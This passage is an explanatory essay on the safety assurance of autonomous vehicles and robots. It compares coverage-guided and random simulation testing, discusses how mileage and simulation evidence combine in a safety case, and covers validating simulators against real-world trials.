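In a further series of tests, coverage ranged from 38% to 68% and was only weakly related to the share of runs that found a fault (r<sup>2</sup> = 0.17, so it accounted for about 17% of the variation). The share of failing runs is not an ideal measure, because a tester who fills more cells may find new kinds of fault without increasing it. Still, *Silent Success* (2026) cites a similar result from ordinary software testing. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied 31,000 sets of tests for five Java systems and found a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and fault detection after allowing for the number of tests.

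The 2019 experiment did not test the more interesting case of faults that appear only when several conditions occur together, in a car that otherwise rarely crashes. Hawkins and Alexander expected coverage to do better in that case.

### Later experiments at a junction

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the comparison in CARLA, a much more detailed driving simulator. Their car used a single camera and had to avoid another vehicle at a T-junction. They listed 12 ways for the two vehicles to come into conflict and six levels for each of eight environmental conditions, such as fog and road friction, which makes about 20 million combinations. Their generator favoured the conflicts and levels it had used least, so it spread its tests evenly over these 60 individual values rather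 than over their combinations.

With no seeded fault, the car failed in 30 of 100 runs under each method. Three seeded faults in its vision system added 28, 21 and 7 failures under coverage-guided testing, and 39, 24 and 10 under random testing. Random testing did better each time, though even the largest of these gaps could easily be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander describe the two methods as similar at finding faults. The benefit they claim for coverage is that it tests every conflict about equally often, which makes the failure rate for each one more trustworthy.

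Dividing a hundred runs among 12 conflicts leaves only about eight for each. Three failures in eight runs would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. In the University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020), Tahir hoped to offer the public a coverage figure together with the vehicle's overall pass and fail rate. Evenly spread tests put the thickest fog in about one run in six, so their pass rate is not the rate to expect on ordinary roads. Converting the test rate into a road rate requires knowing how often each situation really occurs, which testers find hard to estimate.

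Proma and Alexander then tried subtler faults in the same simulation, expecting coverage-guided testing to do better than random testing. The car normally treated an object as a vehicle when its vision system was at least 70% confident. Tahir and Alexander's fault had raised this threshold to 95%, while Proma and Alexander raised it to only 80%. Random testing still revealed more faults overall. But under coverage-guided testing, the car failed less often with one of the faults (27 times) than with no fault, which suggests that chance variation was larger than the fault's effect. The faults were milder, but the car was as crash-prone as before, so this only partly tested the 2019 prediction. A later study of a mine drone by Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, did not include a comparison with random testing.

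Zhao and colleagues' theoretical account of when each approach should work better fits these results fairly well. Suppose testers have 600 runs and 60 boxes, and a fault causes a failure in one-fifth of the runs in a single box. Spreading the runs evenly, ten per box, leaves an 11% chance of missing the fault. If the random generator produces that box once in a thousand runs, random testing has an 89% chance of missing it. If it produces that box once in ten runs, random testing will almost certainly find the fault, and spreading the runs evenly wastes most of them on other boxes.

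Spreading the runs across boxes doesn't help to find a fault that is equally likely to appear in any of them. Many of the seeded faults were probably nearly like this, since a car that misplaces its waypoints or needs more confidence to recognise a vehicle can go wrong almost anywhere. A better test of situation coverage would use faults that appear only in situations the random generator seldom produces.

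## How simulation and real-world trials combine in a safety case

The most obvious real-world evidence that a driverless car is safe is a long record of driving with few accidents. In their 2018 paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Alexander and colleagues call this an invalid solution, plausible in theory but unworkable in practice. They argue that mileage is unstructured. It is evidence when taken as a whole, but nobody can divide it up or relate it to particular parts of the design. Any change to the car therefore invalidates all of it, and developers change driving software all the time. Most miles are also "boring", while the safety case needs to show what the car does in emergencies.

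Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) take a similar view in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*. Alexander was one of the report's 13 contributors, and its publisher, Five AI, was developing driverless cars. Koopman and colleagues estimate that road testing alone would take billions of varied miles for each build of the hardware and software, and that fixing any failure would create a new build, so testing would have to start again. They also criticise California's reporting of miles per disengagement (a disengagement is when the driving system hands over control or a safety driver takes it). A company that wants a good figure has a reason to discourage its safety drivers from stepping in.

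A statistical rule of thumb, which neither paper uses, is that if a system runs for *n* miles or hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, at a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failures is e<sup>-λn</sup>, which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. Koopman and colleagues give a British rate of one reported serious injury per 12.6 million miles in 2016. A car would have to drive about 38 million miles without a serious injury to show that it was no worse than this, and 76 million to show that it was twice as good. A realistic fleet would have some injuries and so need more miles. Deaths are rarer than serious injuries, so a comparison of death rates would take more miles still.

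### Does every change void the evidence?

Commercial driverless fleets can now cover such distances, so the 2018 objections need another look.

Taken literally, the claim about changes is too strong. A new layout for the passenger's screen should not invalidate a vehicle's braking record. But it is much harder to tell what stays the same when a neural network is retrained, and a fleet may drive a long way in total but not very far on any one version of its software.

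If a fleet drives eight million miles a month and updates its software monthly, a month without a serious injury shows only that the rate is below about one per 2.7 million miles, a limit nearly five times the British figure. Twelve such months would lower the limit to one per 32 million miles, but only if all twelve versions were about equally safe. This assumption is the uniformity hypothesis applied to software versions instead of situations. The record also provides little direct evidence about the thirteenth version. It is better evidence about the developer, whose updates have not so far made the cars obviously dangerous.

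If one update raised the serious-injury rate to five times the British figure, the fleet would have about a 96% chance of at least one serious injury that month. The developer would probably find out about the increase, but only after someone was hurt.

Koopman and colleagues propose requiring updated software to pass a large sample of simulated tests, some newly generated and some repeated from earlier versions to check that the update has not broken anything. A good result gives the developer some reason to keep relying on road evidence gathered before the update.

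The objection that mileage is unstructured applies less to a fleet that records its journeys than to a bare total of miles, because developers can sort the records by software version, weather and type of junction. But the resulting groups can be small. If a situation arises once in a million miles, the imagined fleet meets it about 96 times a year. Even if the car never fails in those 96 encounters, its true failure rate in that situation could still be about 3%.

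Uneventful miles are less of a problem than the 2018 paper suggests if the developer is only making a claim about the overall injury rate on the same roads, because the record already includes emergencies at their natural frequency. They are a serious problem if the developer wants to move the fleet to a snowier city. The paper's argument therefore seems right for a new design that needs approval, but overstated for an established fleet that changes gradually and stays where it is.

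Alexander and colleagues also reject a kind of road evidence that would be much easier to gather, a driving test like the one people take. An examiner can pass a learner after a short drive because people apply what they have learned to new situations in familiar ways. Machine learning systems generalise differently. For example, a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change a neural network's output.

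### Adding weaker claims together

If neither simulation nor mileage is enough alone, developers have to combine them. In their 2015 report, Alexander and colleagues argue that strong safety claims can rest on many complementary weaker ones. Their precedent is the aircraft software standard DO-178C, which requires a coverage measure called MC/DC. To meet it, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. They call the stated rationale for trusting MC/DC in a safety-critical role "extremely flimsy", but think the requirement is justifiable because it is one part of a broader safety effort.

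They also write that testing alone gives no grounds for claiming that software fails dangerously less often than once in 10,000 hours (10<sup>-4</sup> per hour), though testing can contribute to claims several orders of magnitude stronger. They credit this to a 2006 paper by McDermid and Kelly.

By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a claim of 10<sup>-4</sup> dangerous failures per hour takes 30,000 hours without one, or about three and a half years on one machine. Some aircraft functions have a target of 10<sup>-9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour, which would take three billion hours to demonstrate. For cars, the British serious-injury rate is about 2.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> per hour, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. That is about 40 times lower than 10<sup>-4</sup>, the limit for testing, although many dangerous failures would injure nobody.

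The 10<sup>-4</sup> limit is practical rather than mathematical. A large fleet can get past it, but only after release. The rule also assumes that the tested hours are a fair sample of the hours of use and that somebody notices every failure. A thousand simulators running at normal speed would log three million hours in about four months, which would be enough to support 10<sup>-6</sup> if both assumptions held. On their own, those hours put a bound only on how often the robot fails in the simulator.

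Combining evidence helps most when the methods miss different things. As an invented example, suppose simulation misses 10% of dangerous faults and track trials miss 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of faults escape both. Now suppose 5 in every 100 faults appear only in a condition nobody on the project has thought of, so both methods always miss them. The share that escapes rises to nearly 7%. Adding a third method with the same blind spot, which misses 20% of the other faults, lowers the share only to about 5.4%, and adding more such methods can't bring it below 5%.

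This could easily happen to the delivery robot. Its developers measure the grip of grass on a test track in July and put the figure into their simulator. The robot then passes on the track and in simulation. The two results agree closely, but they don't independently confirm each other because both depend on one summer measurement.

Using separate teams reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Alexander and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programmers working independently on the same task made mistakes that coincided more often than chance would predict. To add variety, Koopman and colleagues suggest that companies submit the dangerous scenarios they discover to a certification authority, and that independent test houses run competitors' cars through them. If a car failed a private scenario, its developers would get only a vague report, such as that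 it had failed in an interaction with a cyclist, so they could not simply tune it to that test. This would test each car against other companies' experience, but if all the companies test in cities with mild weather, they might still submit few scenarios involving snow.

### A drone in a simulated mine

SCALOFT, a recent York study, shows how far one simulation campaign goes towards a safety case. Proma and colleagues tested a mine-surveying drone in an existing simulator, whose builders had recreated a mine in a laboratory and scanned it with lasers. The drone starts in an open area, flies in past a corner and a wall, and returns the same way. It has to avoid collisions under all operating conditions and slow down when it detects a person within a set distance.

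The researchers chose five factors with two values each: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks it, whether a waypoint lies near a wall, whether the mine is lit or totally dark, and whether a person is present. This gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 situations. The software picks situations at random, marks each on a grid, runs it and logs any breach of the two requirements.

The drone completed its route with the lights on and nothing in the way. In total darkness, it used its depth camera to get round a corner but then hit a bar. The researchers also injected three faults, which they derived from guide words like those in Alexander's 2006 method.

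| Guide word | Injected fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The drone detects people three seconds late | It did not slow down for a person |
| Unintended | The drone gets a false collision signal every 20 seconds | It hit a wall |
| More | The drone counts a waypoint as reached from further away | It went off course and crashed |

Proma and colleagues conclude that the approach is effective for small faults, but their evidence is weak. They do not report how many runs each fault needed, and they do not pair each faulty flight with a fault-free flight in the same situation. Without that pairing, a crash in a dark run could be caused by the darkness rather than the fault. They also do not compare SCALOFT with a rival method, although Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2024), in *Situation Coverage Based Safety Analysis of an Autonomous Aerial Drone*, had planned to use coverage to compare ways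 of generating tests.

The coverage percentage is also flawed because the paper defines it as tested situations divided by generated situations, which is always 100% if the software tests everything it generates. A campaign that generated and tested only 8 of the 32 possible situations would score 100%, despite covering 25% of them. The researchers say their log also records the number of possible situations, so they could calculate the more useful figure, but the paper does not report it. With so few situations, it would be simpler to run all 32 in order. Random selection would need about 130 runs on average to reach them all if each is equally likely.

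The study is meant to help with Activity 29 of York's SACE guidance, which is to check whether the test cases sufficiently cover the range of situations the system may face. The activity comes from the first edition, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Richard Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022). (Heather Hawkins, of the 2019 car experiment, is a different person.) Alexander became a co-author for the July 2026 revision, which changed the verification stage, including the argument pattern that developers follow (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

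A full grid would answer the Activity 29 question only for those five factors. The researchers' description of the mine also lists dust, moisture, airflow, temperature and methane, and they say they kept the grid small to make it manageable. The safety case would need a separate argument that the five factors are the ones that matter.

The collision in the dark shows how one result can affect more than one part of a safety case. The SACE guidance divides the main claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe if it ends up outside it. The mine's operators could allow flights only when the lights are on, so that the first part no longer has to cover darkness. But the lights could still fail during a flight, so for the second part the developers would have to show that the drone could then stop or land safely.

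### Reassurance without information

A safety team could run all 32 situations, see the system pass every one, and feel more confident than it should. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for cases in which a safety activity gives unwarranted assurance ("probative" means tending to prove something). They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

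One way to apply this to a simulation campaign is to ask how an unsafe robot would have performed. Suppose the developers initially think their robot is equally likely to be safe or unsafe on snow. If a safe robot would pass the campaign 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, a pass should raise their confidence that it is safe to about 83%. If the simulator models snow as grass, an unsafe robot would pass as often as a safe one, and their confidence should stay at 50% however long the campaign runs.

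Developers can partly check a simulation campaign by seeding faults. If they weaken the robot's brakes and it still passes, the campaign cannot detect bad brakes. SCALOFT's injected faults at least showed that its monitors could register a failure. But seeding faults only works for problems that the simulator can represent.

If a team blames the simulator whenever the robot fails and credits the robot whenever it passes, the test campaign can never show that the robot is unsafe. The Munich experiment produced both false failures and false passes, and a team can recognise either kind only by comparing the results with evidence from outside the simulator.

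### Checking the simulator against the world

In guidance for York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, Philippa Ryan, Gareth Fletcher and Kazuki Imai describe four levels of testing. In a fully virtual test, the software receives only electronic data. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, it runs on representative hardware with virtual or artificial inputs. In a limited trial, the real system runs on a test track, and in a full trial it runs in public, in uncontrolled conditions. They advise developers to state and justify the purpose of each level, and to establish how far they can trust the simulator's results, "both positive and negative".

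Their own experiment shows why. They tested a driverless golf cart that used cameras, a laser scanner and a neural network to detect people and vehicles and set its speed. In the virtual version, the laser simulation was too slow, so they simulated only the 15 degrees either side of straight ahead. This did not affect the tests they were running, but it would have ruled out testing whether the laser detects a pedestrian stepping in from the side. The simulator also processed only about 57 seconds of data a minute, so it would be half a minute behind after ten minutes.

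The timing also varied from run to run, so the tests were not repeatable. This makes simulation less useful for carrying old evidence across a software update, because if a repeated test gives a different result, the cause may be the new software or only the simulator's timing.

The physical tests also had distortions. The team ran the cart on rollers in a room, used panels to represent people and cars, and shortened all the distances to fit. The cart's vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the range the designers intended, but their readings varied widely at the shorter distances. When a simulation and a trial disagree, the error may therefore be in the trial. Ryan, Fletcher and Imai conclude that a good simulator may sometimes be the better choice, because a realistic physical test is complex and expensive.

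The most informative trials test a prediction the developers wrote down beforehand. For the mine drone, the simulator predicts a collision with a particular bar in the dark. The simulator copies a real laboratory mine, so researchers could pad the bar there, turn off the lights and fly the real drone along the same route. They could also repeat some of the simulated flights that passed, with a dummy in place of the person. Proma and colleagues report no such matched flights. Even if 20 out of 20 flights matched, the simulator could still be wrong in up to about 14% of similar flights, so the developers would want to choose flights where an error would matter most.

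Koopman and colleagues want certification to rest mainly on simulation at very large scale, with track tests to expose defects in the simulator as well as in the car. They see public roads mainly as a place to discover requirements by encountering strange vehicles, vandalised signs, local driving habits and conditions in which the sensors fail. Each discovery should lead to a new requirement, a more faithful simulator, new test cases, or a combination of these. Simon Burton, of the engineering company Bosch, similarly suggests recreating unexpected road events in simulation and varying them to find the system's limits.

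For the delivery robot, one winter trial could be more useful than the million simulated miles. With a grip coefficient of 0.35 for grass, a robot braking from five metres per second should stop in about 3.6 metres. If the real coefficient on snow is 0.15, it will take about 8.5 metres. One measured stop on a snowy verge would expose the error, and the developers could then correct the friction and simulate thousands of verges, speeds and crowds. But if nobody thinks to run that test, they may have to rely on ordinary mileage to reveal the error, and the robot could first slide on snow when people are nearby.
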